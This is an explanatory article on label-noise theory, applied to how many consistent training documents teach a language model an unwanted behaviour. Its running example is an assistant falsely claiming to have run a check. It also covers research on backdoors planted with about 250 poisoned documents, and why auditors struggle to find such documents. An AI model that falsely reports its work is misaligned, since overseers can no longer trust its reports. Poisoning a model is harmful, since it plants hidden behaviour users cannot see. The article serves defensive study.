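# How much consistent signal a model needs to learn an unwanted behaviour: what the theory of noisy labels predicts

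## The question and the terms it needs

Machine-learning researchers call wrong answers in training data "label noise". They have studied for decades how much of it a learner can tolerate, and the results bear on a practical worry about large language models, the systems behind chatbots. These models learn from enormous collections of text, some of which shows habits that no developer wants a model to copy. Most of the text is unrelated to any one such habit or contradicts it, but a small part may show the habit repeatedly and always in the same way.

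Suppose a developer trains a model on 1,000,000 documents, and in 250 of them, or one in 4,000, an assistant claims to have run a check that it never ran. These 250 documents form a consistent signal, meaning that they all point to the same unwanted behaviour. The other documents either have no bearing on checks or show assistants behaving in many different ways when a check comes up. What determines whether the model will make such false claims itself?

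In most work on label noise, the correct labels are the signal and the wrong ones obscure it. Here the signal is the unwanted behaviour, because it is the consistent part of the data, and ordinary text is the background. The same mathematics applies under the important assumption that the background acts like random noise.

### How a model learns from examples

A language model is a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers (weights) that turn an input into a prediction. The label is the answer that a training example supplies for its input, such as "7" for a picture of a handwritten seven, or the next word or piece of a word for a stretch of text. The loss measures how poorly the model predicted the label. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard version, minus the logarithm of the probability that the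 model gave to the label. A label with probability 1/2 then has a loss of one bit, and a label with probability 1/1,024 has a loss of ten bits. Gradient descent lowers the loss by computing which way to nudge each weight for a small batch of examples, making those changes, and repeating the process with the next batch.

Developers train models in stages. During pretraining, a model works through billions or trillions of examples and gains a broad base of information, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, more specific set of examples, such as radiology images. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, and a reward or penalty replaces the label. That reward may be based on human preferences or on an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a maths problem is correct.

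### Where a small consistent signal comes from

One source of unwanted signal is the documents that a filter misses. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered the pretraining data to produce a model without knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Their pipeline first checks each document for words on a blocklist. Documents with two or more such words can go on to a classifier, a small model that judges the content, while 91.58% of the pretraining documents passed on the word check alone. The team chose to remove too much rather than too little, but a document that covers the subject in unusual words can still pass. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) adds that documents without a "biology" label may still contain biology. Whatever a filter misses stays in the training data, as *DETER* (2026) notes for medical text. A filter that catches 99% of 25,000 unwanted documents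 leaves 250 in the training data.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, think a model might learn something even from so few examples. They cite GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Its training documents were in English, with only an occasional French sentence, but researchers could still get it to produce basic French.

Feedback is another source, because the people and programs that grade a model's answers sometimes approve wrong ones. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, says that raters tend to find longer answers more helpful and may prefer a fluent wrong answer to a correct one. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates the share of wrong labels in three collections of human preferences: 3.58% in HelpSteer, 38.97% in HH-RLHF and 47.77% in SHP. The last two estimates are so high that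 they probably include honest disagreement as well as mistakes.

Automatic graders also make mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, separates false positives (the grader approves a wrong answer) from false negatives (it rejects a right one). On MATH-500, a set of maths problems, one language model used as a grader approved 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. A rule-based checker approved no wrong answers but rejected 10.4% of right ones. In the running example, the overall error rate matters less than whether the wrong approvals are for the same false claim. A million graded answers that include 250 approvals of the same false claim would match the situation described above.

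Finally, someone may plant the documents. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who can alter a fixed number of training examples, for instance by editing public web pages. The attacker wants to create a backdoor, a behaviour that the model shows only when the input contains a particular feature, the trigger. The running example's figure of 250 comes from the paper's experiments, where that many planted documents were enough to backdoor models of very different sizes.

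### Kinds of error

If clerks type in the digit shown in each handwritten image, and a software glitch then replaces one label in ten with a different digit, chosen at random regardless of the image, the result is random label noise with a noise rate η of 0.1. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives the usual definition, in which there are c possible labels and the true one is kept with probability 1 − η and replaced by each of the others with probability η/(c − 1). In the example, each wrong digit has a probability of about 1.1%, so the errors don't consistently point to any other labelling rule.

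Noise can also depend on the class. If the glitch turns sevens into ones more often than into anything else, the error depends on the true digit but not on the particular image. If untidy sevens are mislabelled more often than neat ones, the noise depends on the input. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) recommends input-dependent noise as the better model of real annotation errors. *CleanRM* (2026) finds the same pattern in human feedback, where raters agree when one answer plainly ignores the instructions, and their error rates vary from sample to sample. Noise can also depend on the labeller, since one clerk may be more careful than another. *Rethinking Noisy Label Models* (2021) points out that the standard models assume a single process behind every error in a dataset.

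A coherent error comes from one wrong rule applied everywhere. For example, a clerk who believes that a seven with a crossbar is a four will type "4" every time. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, put random and coherent errors into Wikipedia paragraphs. The random version replaced each name with an arbitrary name of the same type. The coherent version replaced every "France" with "Japan" and every "Paris" with "Tokyo", so the false text was consistent with itself. Gupta and Joshi make a similar distinction for automatic graders. A grader's error is systematic if it depends on some property of the answer, such as a keyword. A model can learn to produce that keyword, but it cannot learn to trigger errors that occur at random.

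In adversarial noise, someone chooses the errors for their effect. A saboteur might add a small square to the corner of some images and label all of those images "0". Planted errors are usually coherent too, and Krestnikov treats his coherent condition as a model of them. Class-dependent noise can also be coherent, for example when every seven is labelled "1".

### Number and share

For random noise, a single number, the signal share s, describes how much signal is left. Suppose there are two possible labels and the noise rate η is 0.4, so that 60 of 100 labels are right and 40 are wrong. On average, 20 reliable labels and 80 coin tosses would give the same mixture, so s = 1 − 2η = 0.2. At η = 0.5, s is zero and the labels carry no information about the rule.

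You can lower the signal share s by replacing good labels with random ones or by adding randomly labelled examples, and the two methods affect learning differently. Suppose you have 1,000 correctly labelled images. Giving 500 of them random labels lowers s to one half, and so does keeping all 1,000 and adding 1,000 randomly labelled ones, but the second method leaves twice as many good examples. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, objected that earlier studies had only replaced good labels, and so had not separated the effect of losing good examples from the effect of adding noisy ones. They added α randomly labelled examples for each good one, which gives s = 1/(1 + α), and found that losing good examples hurts learning more than adding noisy ones. This α is the dilution ratio. In the running example it would be 3,999 if the other documents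 behaved like random labels.

The same distinction between number and share applies to documents. Adding a second million unrelated documents to the corpus halves the share of consistent ones but leaves their number at 250. Deleting 125 of the 250 halves both. In the experiments of Souly and colleagues, 250 planted documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model (600 million weights) and 0.00016% for the largest (13 billion). If the share determined the effect, the largest model should have been much harder to affect, whereas if the number did, model size should have made little difference.

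The signal share also depends on what counts as background. Rolnick and colleagues diluted CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, with noise from different sources. Randomly labelled images from a similar dataset did about half as much harm as mislabelled CIFAR-10 images, and patterns of pure static did almost none. Irrelevant documents may therefore barely dilute the signal. The local signal share, which counts only examples that the model treats as the same kind of input, is often more useful. If only 1,000 of the million documents show an assistant reporting on a check, and 750 of those reports are true or false at random, the local signal share is 25%, a thousand times the share in the whole corpus.

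### What it means to have learned a behaviour

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that can find the best allocation of staff to tasks but still assigns responsibilities by gender or age. In that paper's mathematical model, the chance of success on a task keeps rising with capability but peaks in a middle band of propensity. For example, if the choice is between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500, a reckless system and a very timid one will both pass over the 50% chance of $30, which has the highest average payoff.

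The false claims in the running example concern propensity, because any competent language model can write "I ran the check" and the 250 documents can only change how likely it is to do so. Filters like those O'Brien and colleagues built target capability instead. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that the EU's code of practice for AI requires providers to examine their models' propensities as well as their capabilities.

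Acquisition means learning to do something the model could not do before, and elicitation means bringing out an ability it already had. Donoway and colleagues stress that the two can look identical before fine-tuning, because a hidden ability and a missing one may produce the same score. But they should need very different amounts of data. Asked "What is 2 + 2?", a model could reasonably reply "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". One example is enough to show which kind of reply the trainer wants, without teaching the model any arithmetic. More generally, if a learner starts with 1,024 equally likely rules, an example that fits only one of them removes all ten bits of its uncertainty.

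A model can also fit its training examples without learning any rule, which is called memorisation. To test for this, Donoway and colleagues add up the loss on each training example when the model first sees it, then subtract the total loss the finished model would have on the same number of new examples. The difference measures the information the model has learned that it can use elsewhere. If the labels are random among k possibilities, both totals are about n log k for n examples, so the difference is about zero even if the model has memorised every label. A model that has memorised the 250 documents could recite them from their opening lines, but it has learned the behaviour only if it makes false claims about checks in conversations unlike any of those documents.

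### Why there is no single minimum

We can say how much signal a model needs only after fixing the task, the learner and the test of success. Some tasks involve a single choice, such as how to format the answer to 2 + 2, while others consist of many separate facts. If a skill needs 100 facts and each document supplies one at random, Donoway and colleagues' analysis implies that a learner will need about 519 documents on average to see them all. With 250 documents, it will miss about eight of the facts.

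The learner matters just as much. Rolnick and colleagues trained several networks on handwritten digits with 100 random labels for every correct one. The simplest, a perceptron, reached about 40% accuracy, and a convolutional network, a design suited to images, reached 91%. Donoway and colleagues show that even with the same network and dataset, the training procedure can change how much usable information the network absorbs.

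The test of success is partly a choice, and it affects how many examples a model needs. Rolnick and colleagues found that models needed more good examples as the noise or the required accuracy increased. Souly and colleagues trained models to produce gibberish after a trigger, and counted an attack as successful when the trigger raised the output's perplexity, a measure of its unpredictability, by more than 50. A higher threshold could have increased the number of documents needed, but not reduced it.

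## How much data a rule needs under random label noise

As examples accumulate, a consistent signal adds up while random errors tend to cancel out. The amount of data a learner needs depends on how quickly the signal outgrows the remaining random error. For a single yes-or-no question, a short calculation gives this amount.

### A majority vote

Suppose n clerks each label the same image "1" or "7", and a learner adopts the more common label. A share s of the labels are reliable and all agree, and the rest are coin tosses. Each clerk therefore gives the consistent label, the one the reliable clerks agree on, with probability (1 + s)/2 and the other label with probability (1 − s)/2. These probabilities differ by s, so the consistent label leads by ns votes on average, and the learner can adopt the other label only if random variation cancels that whole lead.

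Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent random quantities, limits how often this can happen:

probability of failure ≤ exp(−ns²/2)

To keep the probability of failure at or below some small number δ, set the right-hand side equal to δ and solve for n:

n = 2 ln(1/δ)/s²

For a 1% chance of failure (δ = 0.01), the top of this fraction is about 9.21, which gives the following figures.

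| Signal share s | Labels needed (n) | Average lead (ns) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 230 | 46 |
| 0.1 | 921 | 92 |
| 0.01 | 92,100 | 921 |
| 0.001 | 9.2 million | 9,210 |
| 0.00025 | 147 million | 36,800 |

A signal ten times weaker needs a hundred times as many labels. When s falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the average number of reliable labels, which equals the average lead, rises only tenfold, from 92 to 921. About 99% of the additional labels are coin tosses.

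The square appears because the lead grows in proportion to n, while the random swing grows only as √n. With 921 labels and s = 0.1, the lead is 92 and the swing (one standard deviation) is about 30. With the same 921 labels and s = 0.01, the lead is 9 and the swing is still about 30. Keeping s at 0.01 but using a hundred times as many labels increases the lead to 921 and the swing to about 300.

Hoeffding's inequality overestimates the number of labels needed. At s = 0.1, a more exact calculation gives about 540 instead of 921, but both estimates grow as 1/s².

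Gentile and Helmbold (1998), in *Improved Lower Bounds for Learning from Noisy Examples*, showed that even a cleverer method than voting needs a number of labels that grows as 1/s². They compared the information a learner must gain about the rule with the information that noisy labels can carry, which shrinks as (1 − 2η)², or s². A yes-or-no label carries at most about 0.0072 bits when s = 0.1 and 0.000072 bits when s = 0.01. Picking one rule out of 1,024 takes ten bits, so a learner needs at least about 1,400 labels in the first case and 140,000 in the second.

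### Choosing among many rules

A learner usually sees many different inputs once each, rather than the same input a thousand times, and has to choose a rule that covers them all. In *Learning From Noisy Examples*, Angluin and Laird (1988) worked out how much data this takes when the labels contain random errors.

Angluin and Laird give the example of a customs official who learns to recognise smugglers by sight. During training, inspectors search every traveller, so the official finds out who was smuggling. The official has N candidate rules, one of which is right, and needs a rule that differs from the right one on at most a fraction ε of travellers. Angluin and Laird set ε = 0.2. They also allow a 2% chance (δ = 0.02) that the training period is so unrepresentative that the official ends up with a worse rule.

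If the inspectors never make mistakes, the official can discard every rule that is wrong about even one traveller. About (1/ε) ln(N/δ) travellers are enough, or 55 for 1,000 rules. A rule that is wrong about more than a fifth of travellers has less than an 80% chance of being right about each one. Its chance of being right about all 55 is at most about five in a million, so even if 999 of the rules are this bad, the official will probably discard them all.

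One wrong label can ruin this method by eliminating the right rule. The textbook chapter *Learning in the Presence of Noise* describes another learner with the same weakness. It starts with a list of every condition that an input might have to meet, and deletes any condition that an example labelled positive violates. A single negative example mislabelled as positive can make it permanently delete a correct condition. To cope with noise, a learner must base its choice on totals over many examples.

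Angluin and Laird therefore choose the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels. The right rule disagrees only where an inspector made a mistake, which happens at the noise rate η. A rule that differs from the right one on a fraction d of travellers disagrees with the label in two situations: the two rules differ and the label is correct, or they agree and the label is wrong. Its total rate of disagreement is

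d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η = η + d(1 − 2η)

Noise thus shrinks the gap between the right rule and every other rule by the same factor, 1 − 2η, which is the signal share s. An unacceptable rule has d greater than ε, so it trails by at least ε(1 − 2η). The sample has to be large enough to reveal a gap of that size for all N rules at once, and Angluin and Laird's proof shows that this number of examples, m, is enough:

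m = 2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²)

If the learner knows only an upper limit on η, that limit replaces η in the formula. The formula is the majority-vote law with two changes. The gap is ε(1 − 2η) instead of s, and ln(2N/δ) replaces ln(1/δ) because a fluke in favour of any one of the wrong rules could lead the learner to choose that rule.

For the customs official with 1,000 rules, the bound is about 711 travellers if 5% of the labels are wrong, 14,400 if 40% are wrong, and 5.8 million if 49.5% are wrong. Adding candidate rules raises the bound much less. At 40% noise, going from 1,000 rules to a million raises it from 14,400 to 23,000.

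The ε² in the formula is avoidable. Angluin and Laird report that Laird had already found a bound that grows as 1/ε. *Noise in Classification* (2020) explains why random noise allows this. Wherever a wrong rule differs from the right one, the labels still agree more often with the right one on average, so every difference is evidence against the wrong rule. Laird's bound still grows as 1/s². In the version given in *Binary Classification with Classical Instances and Quantum Labels* (2020), the noise factor is 1/(1 − exp(−s²/2)), which is about 50 at s = 0.2, 200 at s = 0.1 and 20,000 at s = 0.01.

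The learner does not need to know the noise rate in advance. Angluin and Laird's procedure first guesses that η is below 1/4, then 3/8, then 7/16, each time halving the distance to 1/2 and drawing a larger sample. It stops when some rule disagrees with clearly fewer examples than the current guess allows. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) rederives the total number of examples this search needs, which also grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2η)².

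These formulas are poor at predicting the absolute amount of data a neural network needs. A network with a billion weights of 16 bits each has 2 to the power of 16 billion possible settings. If each setting counted as a separate rule, the noise-free formula would give a requirement of more than 100 billion examples at ε = 0.1, but networks of that size learn many things from far fewer. The formulas are more useful for predicting how the requirement changes as the signal weakens.

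### The law and the 250 documents

Suppose first that all 1,000,000 documents in a corpus deal with the same situation, an assistant reporting on a check. In 250 of them the assistant consistently makes a false claim, and each of the other 999,750 tells the truth or makes a false claim at random. The signal share is then 0.00025, and the law predicts that a reliable vote would take 147 million documents. With only 1,000,000, the false claims lead by 250 on average, but that lead typically varies by about 1,000, so they would win the vote only about 60% of the time.

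Under the same assumption, if k of the n documents are consistent, then s = k/n and the requirement becomes k²/n ≥ 9.21. A corpus of a million documents therefore needs about 3,030 consistent ones, and a corpus of 100 million needs ten times as many. Halving the number of consistent documents reduces k²/n by the same factor as quadrupling the size of the corpus. This agrees with Rolnick and colleagues' finding that losing good examples hurts more than adding noisy ones.

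If only 1,000 documents deal with checks, the local signal share is 0.25 and, by the same formula, only 147 documents are needed, a million times fewer than before. The 250 consistent documents could outweigh about 6,500 random ones.

The prediction therefore depends almost entirely on how many other documents affect the behaviour that the 250 planted documents teach. If every document in the corpus did, the number of planted documents needed for a backdoor should grow with the square root of the corpus size. Souly and colleagues found that this number stayed nearly constant, which suggests that most ordinary text has no effect on the planted behaviour.

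### More than two labels

A learner can tolerate a larger share of wrong labels when there are more classes, because the errors are spread across more of them. Suppose 80% of the labels in a ten-digit task are wrong, with the errors falling evenly on the nine other digits. The correct digit still gets 20% of the labels, while each wrong digit gets about 8.9%. With K classes and evenly spread errors, the correct class remains the most common label as long as the noise rate η is below (K − 1)/K, which is 50% for two classes and 90% for ten. Its lead over each wrong class is 1 − ηK/(K − 1), or about 0.11 in this example. This lead replaces s, and by Hoeffding's inequality, applied to each of the nine wrong classes, the learner needs about 1,100 labels for a 1% chance of failure.

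In *Label Noise*, Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) tested the limit by training a small convolutional network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with increasing amounts of this even noise. Accuracy stayed close to its best level until the noise approached 90%, then fell sharply. With two classes and a simpler model, accuracy dropped at 50% noise.

A language model chooses among tens of thousands of possible next words or pieces of words. If 1% of the examples consistently gave one continuation and the rest were spread evenly over 50,000 others, the consistent one would be about 500 times as common as any other. Real text is much less evenly spread, so some other continuations would be far more common than in this example. Being the most common continuation may also matter little, because a model that reproduced the frequencies in its data would still give the consistent one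 only about 1% of the time.

Whether errors fall evenly matters most when the correct answer is uncertain. Suppose a blurred digit has a 55% chance of being a one and a 45% chance of being a seven, and a glitch turns a fifth of all ones into sevens. The label "7" now has a probability of 56%, so it has replaced "1" as the more common label. A digit that is clearly a one would still be labelled "1" in 80% of cases. Zhu and colleagues prove that only even noise is harmless for every possible set of inputs. If each input has one definite answer, uneven noise is also harmless as long as the correct label remains the most common one for every input.

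### Noise that depends on the input

When some inputs are noisier than others, the average noise rate can be misleading. Angluin and Laird give an example with two inputs, a and b, which should both have the label "+". Input a makes up 10% of the data, and 60% of its labels are wrong. Input b makes up the other 90%, and 48% of its labels are wrong. Overall, 49.2% of the labels are wrong, which is under half. But a learner that minimises disagreements will choose the rule that only b is positive, because that rule disagrees with 47.2% of the labels. More data makes this error more likely.

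To handle such cases, Zhu and colleagues define a relative signal strength for each input. For each wrong class, they divide the best class's lead over it in the noisy labels by its lead in the clean ones. The strength is the smallest of these ratios. For instance, if the second of three classes is certainly correct and the noisy labels have probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, the strength is (0.6 − 0.3)/1 = 0.3. If the noisy labels favour a wrong class, the strength is zero. With two classes and random flips, it equals 1 − 2η, which is the signal share s at a single input. In Angluin and Laird's example, it is zero at a and 0.04 at b.

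Zhu and colleagues then consider problems in which the strength exceeds some value κ on all but a fraction q of inputs. The extra error of a learner that ignores the noise, compared with the best possible rule, has two parts. The first is at most q, and more data does not remove it. The second shrinks roughly as 1/(κ√n), so if κ falls by a factor of ten, keeping this part constant takes a hundred times as much data, in line with the 1/s² law.

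They also prove that no method given only the noisy labels can do much better in the worst case. Ignoring the noise and choosing the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on the noisy labels is therefore nearly optimal. A method given more information about the noise, such as which inputs had misleading labels, could still do better.

Human labelling errors seem to leave a usable signal on most inputs. In one relabelled version of the CIFAR-10 photographs, 40.21% of the labels are wrong, but Zhu and colleagues estimate that the noisy labels favour a wrong class on no more than 4% of the images. They trained a linear classifier on these labels, using image features from DINOv2, a network trained without labels. It reached 95.71% accuracy with no correction for noise, while the best competing method, built for noisy labels, reached 96.34%. On four less noisy sets of human labels for the same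 images, the linear classifier was more accurate than the competing methods, at about 98.7%.

Ignoring the noise worked much less well when Zhu and colleagues trained all of ResNet-50 on noisy labels. Accuracy declined steadily as the noise increased, because a large network can fit the wrong labels individually. The theory assumes a limited set of rules, which fits a linear classifier on fixed features better than a network that can change all its weights.

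### Errors chosen by an adversary

The calculations so far rely on errors that partly cancel. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, studied an opponent who prevents this. The opponent knows the right rule and the learner's current state, and with a fixed probability replaces each example with anything it chooses. They proved that for almost any set of candidate rules, a learner can guarantee an error of at most ε only if the rate of planted examples is below ε/(1 + ε).

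The proof constructs two situations that produce identical data, shown here in a simpler setup from Gentile and Helmbold. Suppose one handwritten digit in ten is a seven with a crossbar, and the learner has to decide whether such digits are sevens or fours. Among 10,000 correctly labelled examples, 1,000 show a crossed seven with the label "7". The opponent adds 1,000 more with the label "4". Each label now appears on 1,000 crossed sevens, and the data would be the same if crossed sevens were really fours and the opponent had planted the examples labelled "7". The learner can only guess, and a wrong guess gives an error rate of 10%. The planted examples are one in eleven of the total, or 0.1/1.1.

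Random errors at that rate would be almost harmless, because they would fall on all kinds of digits and leave about 91% of the crossed sevens correctly labelled. According to *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025), learners can reach any accuracy under random noise at a rate below one half, but under adversarial noise the noise rate is essentially a lower limit on the error.

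Below the limit, learning is possible but can take a lot of data. If the rate of planted examples is below the limit of ε/(1 + ε) by a margin Δ, *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* shows that a learner needs on the order of ε/Δ² + d/Δ examples, where d measures how varied the candidate rules are. With ε = 0.1, the first term is 1,000 when Δ is 0.01 and 100,000 when Δ is 0.001. Δ corresponds to s here because it measures how far the honest examples outnumber the planted ones where it matters.

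Random noise can be just as damaging if the learner sees only one kind of example. Suppose the customs official studies only people whom the inspectors reported as smugglers, and some of those reports are wrong. With no ordinary travellers for comparison, the official cannot tell a rare type of smuggler from a common type of innocent traveller whom inspectors sometimes accuse. Kearns and Li show that the tolerable noise rate then falls from nearly one half to below ε/(1 + ε), at least when the learner does not know the exact noise rate.

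If an attacker planted the 250 documents of the running example, 0.025% of the examples would be planted. Under Kearns and Li's limit, no learner could then guarantee an error below about 0.025%. Kearns and Li also show that, with enough data, minimising disagreements keeps the error within ε if the rate of planted examples is below ε/4, which here means an error of about 0.1%. Both figures are averages over all inputs, so they can hide a behaviour that appears only in rare ones. If one conversation in 4,000 involves a check, a model could make a false claim in every such conversation and still be wrong only 0.025% of the time. A backdoor whose trigger never occurs in ordinary text would add nothing to the average error.

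### When most of the data is untrustworthy

Adversarial data can also make up the majority. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) assumes that only a share s of the examples come from the source of interest and that the rest could be anything. If s is one half, the other half might be a shifted copy of the genuine data. Nothing in the data would then show which half was genuine, so no method can guarantee a single right answer.

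A method can still guarantee a short list of answers, at least one of which is close to the truth. Charikar and colleagues call this list-decodable learning. It works because an opponent's planted examples can shift the answer only a little if they resemble the genuine ones, and if they look very different, the method can separate them out as their own group. If a fraction s of the data is genuine, the list needs roughly 1/s entries, or about ten when s is a tenth. To choose from a list of m entries, the learner needs only about log(m) examples that someone has checked.

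The accuracy of the best entry depends on the task. For estimating an average, its distance from the true average is at most on the order of σ√(ln(2/s)/s), where σ limits the spread of the genuine data in any one direction. This is about 5.5σ when s = 0.1. The guarantee is informative when each data point consists of 10,000 numbers, because a single genuine point can then easily lie 100σ from the average. For classification with a linear rule, Charikar and colleagues call their general bound essentially vacuous, because a rule that favours neither label on any input would also satisfy it.

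The running example is too extreme for this guarantee to help. With s = 1/4,000, the list would have about 4,000 entries, and the best of them might be about 190σ from the truth. The theorem also requires at least as many genuine examples as there are numbers in each data point, so with 250 genuine examples it covers points of at most 250 numbers. A genuine point of that size is typically within about 16σ of the average. A list of several thousand documents picked at random would therefore do better than the guarantee, because it would very probably include one of the 250 genuine examples.

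## Signals that are present but hard to find

The sample-size formulas for random noise show when a dataset contains enough information to single out a rule, but they don't cover how hard that information is to extract. Extracting it involves three tasks, each with its own limit: noticing that the dataset contains a signal, finding which examples carry it, and working out its rule in a feasible amount of computing time.

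### Noticing a signal without finding it

Suppose an auditor scores each of the 1,000,000 documents for how strongly it suggests a false claim about a check. Ordinary documents score 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. The 250 or so documents that carry the signal have the same spread, but their average is higher by μ. Donoho and Jin (2004) study this kind of mixture in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* and ask how large μ must be before anyone can tell that some scores are shifted.

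The best evidence that signal documents are present is a slight excess of moderately high scores. Adding up all the scores does not help much, because if μ is 1.66, the signal documents add about 417 to a total that varies by about 1,000 by chance. The highest scores are also a poor guide, because the highest of a million ordinary scores is usually close to 5.

Donoho and Jin describe the rarity of the signal by a number β and its strength by a number r. Of n items, n^(1−β) carry the signal, and the shift is μ = √(2r ln n). With n = 1,000,000 and β = 0.6, there are about 251 signal items. The signal becomes detectable when r exceeds this boundary:

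r = β − 1/2, if β is between 1/2 and 3/4

r = (1 − √(1 − β))², if β is between 3/4 and 1

Above the boundary, the error rate of the best test shrinks to zero as n grows, while below it no test does better than guessing. The statistician Yuri Ingster proved this first, and Jin later proved it independently.

The formula comes from counting the scores above a cut-off of √(2q ln n). Leaving out factors that change slowly with n, about n^(1−q) ordinary scores exceed the cut-off, and chance makes this count vary by about n^((1−q)/2). About n^(1−β−(√q−√r)²) signal scores also exceed it. The signal is detectable when this number is larger than the chance variation. For weaker signals, the best choice is q = 4r, which puts the cut-off at twice the shift and reduces the condition to r > β − 1/2. For stronger signals, twice the shift would lie above nearly every ordinary score, so the best choice is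 q = 1, which gives the second line.

An auditor who does not know β or r cannot calculate the best cut-off, but a method called higher criticism tries them all. The name comes from the statistician John Tukey, who described a young researcher with 250 tests, 11 of them significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce 12.5 on average, so the 11 are not evidence of a real effect. Higher criticism makes this comparison at every cut-off. It subtracts the count expected by chance from the actual count, divides by the standard deviation, and keeps the largest result. Donoho and Jin prove that it works everywhere above the boundary. In a simulation in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (Donoho and Jin, 2014), 1,000 of a million scores were shifted by 2, and the method clearly separated datasets with the signal from datasets without it.

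Finding the signal items takes a much larger shift than detecting that some are present. *Rare and Weak effects in Large-Scale Inference* (Jin and Ke, 2014) gives separate boundaries for finding most of them (r = β) and for finding all of them without a mistake (r = (1 + √(1 − β))²). For a million items with about 251 signals, the boundaries are as follows:

| Goal | r | Shift in standard deviations |
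|---|---|---|
| Notice that a signal exists | 0.10 | 1.66 |
| Notice it from the highest score alone | 0.14 | 1.93 |
| Find most of the signal items | 0.60 | 4.07 |
| Find all of them and nothing else | 2.66 | 8.58 |

With a shift of 3, an auditor would know that the corpus had a problem but not which documents to delete. About 32 ordinary documents, give or take 6, would score above 4 by chance, and the signal adds about 40. A total of 72 leaves little doubt that something is there. But nearly half of those 72 documents are ordinary, and 211 of the 251 signal documents score below 4.

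These boundaries describe what happens as n grows without limit, so they are only approximate when n is a million. At a shift of 1.66, the best cut-off is 3.32. About 444 ordinary documents exceed it, give or take 21, and the signal adds only 12, too few to notice against that variation. Donoho and Jin warn that the sample needed close to the boundary can be enormous.

A watermark in AI-written text can also be detectable when the words that carry it can't be picked out. Watermarking links each word to a number between 0 and 1 that only the holder of a secret key can compute, and favours words with high numbers. Editing breaks this link for some words. *Optimal Watermark Localization in Mixed-Source Large Language Model Texts* (Blanchet, Cai and colleagues, 2026) assumes that about n^(1−p) of a text's n words keep the watermark. Two more exponents describe the text. The exponent q is larger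 when each next word is more predictable, and v is larger when there are more rare words to choose from. Detecting the watermark requires both p + q and 2p + q − v to be below 1. Picking out even some of the words that keep it, with almost no false alarms, requires p + q to be below 1 and p to be below v. With p = 0.3, q = 0.2 and v = 0.1, the key holder could tell that a long text had a watermark but not which words carried it. Whatever the exponents, no method that judges each word by its own number can sort all the words correctly.

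A model may still learn something from the documents even if an audit finds no signal in them. The auditor has one score per document, while the model trains on the whole text and may pick up features that the score leaves out.

### A weak direction among many

The auditor in this example knew what to score. When an auditor doesn't, a common approach is to represent each document as a long list of numbers and look for the direction in which the documents vary most, called the leading principal component. If 250 documents all differ from the rest in the same way, they add variance in one direction.

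Chance also makes some directions look more variable than others. Suppose each document consists of 10,000 independent numbers with a variance of 1. In a sample of a million documents, the direction that varies most will have a variance of about 1.21. This chance variation can hide a real but weak signal.

The signal disappears from the leading component at the Baik–Ben Arous–Péché transition, named after the mathematicians who described it in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*. With N numbers per document and M documents, the critical variance is 1 + √(N/M), which is 1.1 here. *Painleve formulas of the limiting distributions for non-null complex sample covariance matrices* gives this value in an equivalent form. If the true variance in the signal's direction is below the critical value, the largest variance in the sample is the same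 as it would be without any signal. The leading component is then almost at right angles to the signal's direction and carries no information about it. The original result was for complex Gaussian data, and *The largest eigenvalues of sample covariance matrices for a spiked population* (2008) describes extensions to real and non-Gaussian data.

If each of the 250 documents is shifted by a distance L along the common direction, together they add about 0.00025L² to the variance. This reaches the required 0.1 only when L is 20 standard deviations. Beyond that point, the leading component's correlation with the true direction rises abruptly, reaching about 0.85 at L = 28.

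An auditor who knew the direction would notice a shift of 3 by scoring the documents along it. Not knowing the direction makes the signal about seven times harder to notice with this method. Other methods may do better, for instance by using the fact that only a few documents are shifted.

### Rules that are expensive to compute

Sometimes the data identify a single rule, but no known method can find it in a reasonable time. The standard example is learning parity with noise. Suppose each training example has 100 features, each equally likely to be "yes" or "no". A secret list names some of these features. The label is "odd" if an odd number of the listed features are "yes", and "even" otherwise. Random noise then flips each label with probability η, as in the definition in *Quantum approaches to learning parity with noise* (2026). The learner has to recover the list.

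There are 2^100 possible lists, or about 1.3 × 10^30. Any wrong list gives the wrong answer on exactly half of all possible inputs, so Angluin and Laird's formula applies with ε = 1/2. At η = 0.4, about 15,000 labels are enough for a 99% chance that the right list disagrees with the fewest labels. But a computer testing a billion billion lists per second would need about 40,000 years to try them all.

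The problem is easy without noise because each label gives an equation, and Gaussian elimination solves the system by adding equations together until each contains one unknown. According to *Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications* (2026), solving m equations with d unknowns takes on the order of md² steps, which is about a million here.

This method fails on noisy labels because adding labels also combines their errors. If each label has a signal share s, the sum of k labels has a signal share of only s^k. At η = 0.4, s is 0.2, so the sum of two labels has a share of 0.04. Elimination typically adds dozens of labels together, and the sum of 50 has a share of about 10^−35.

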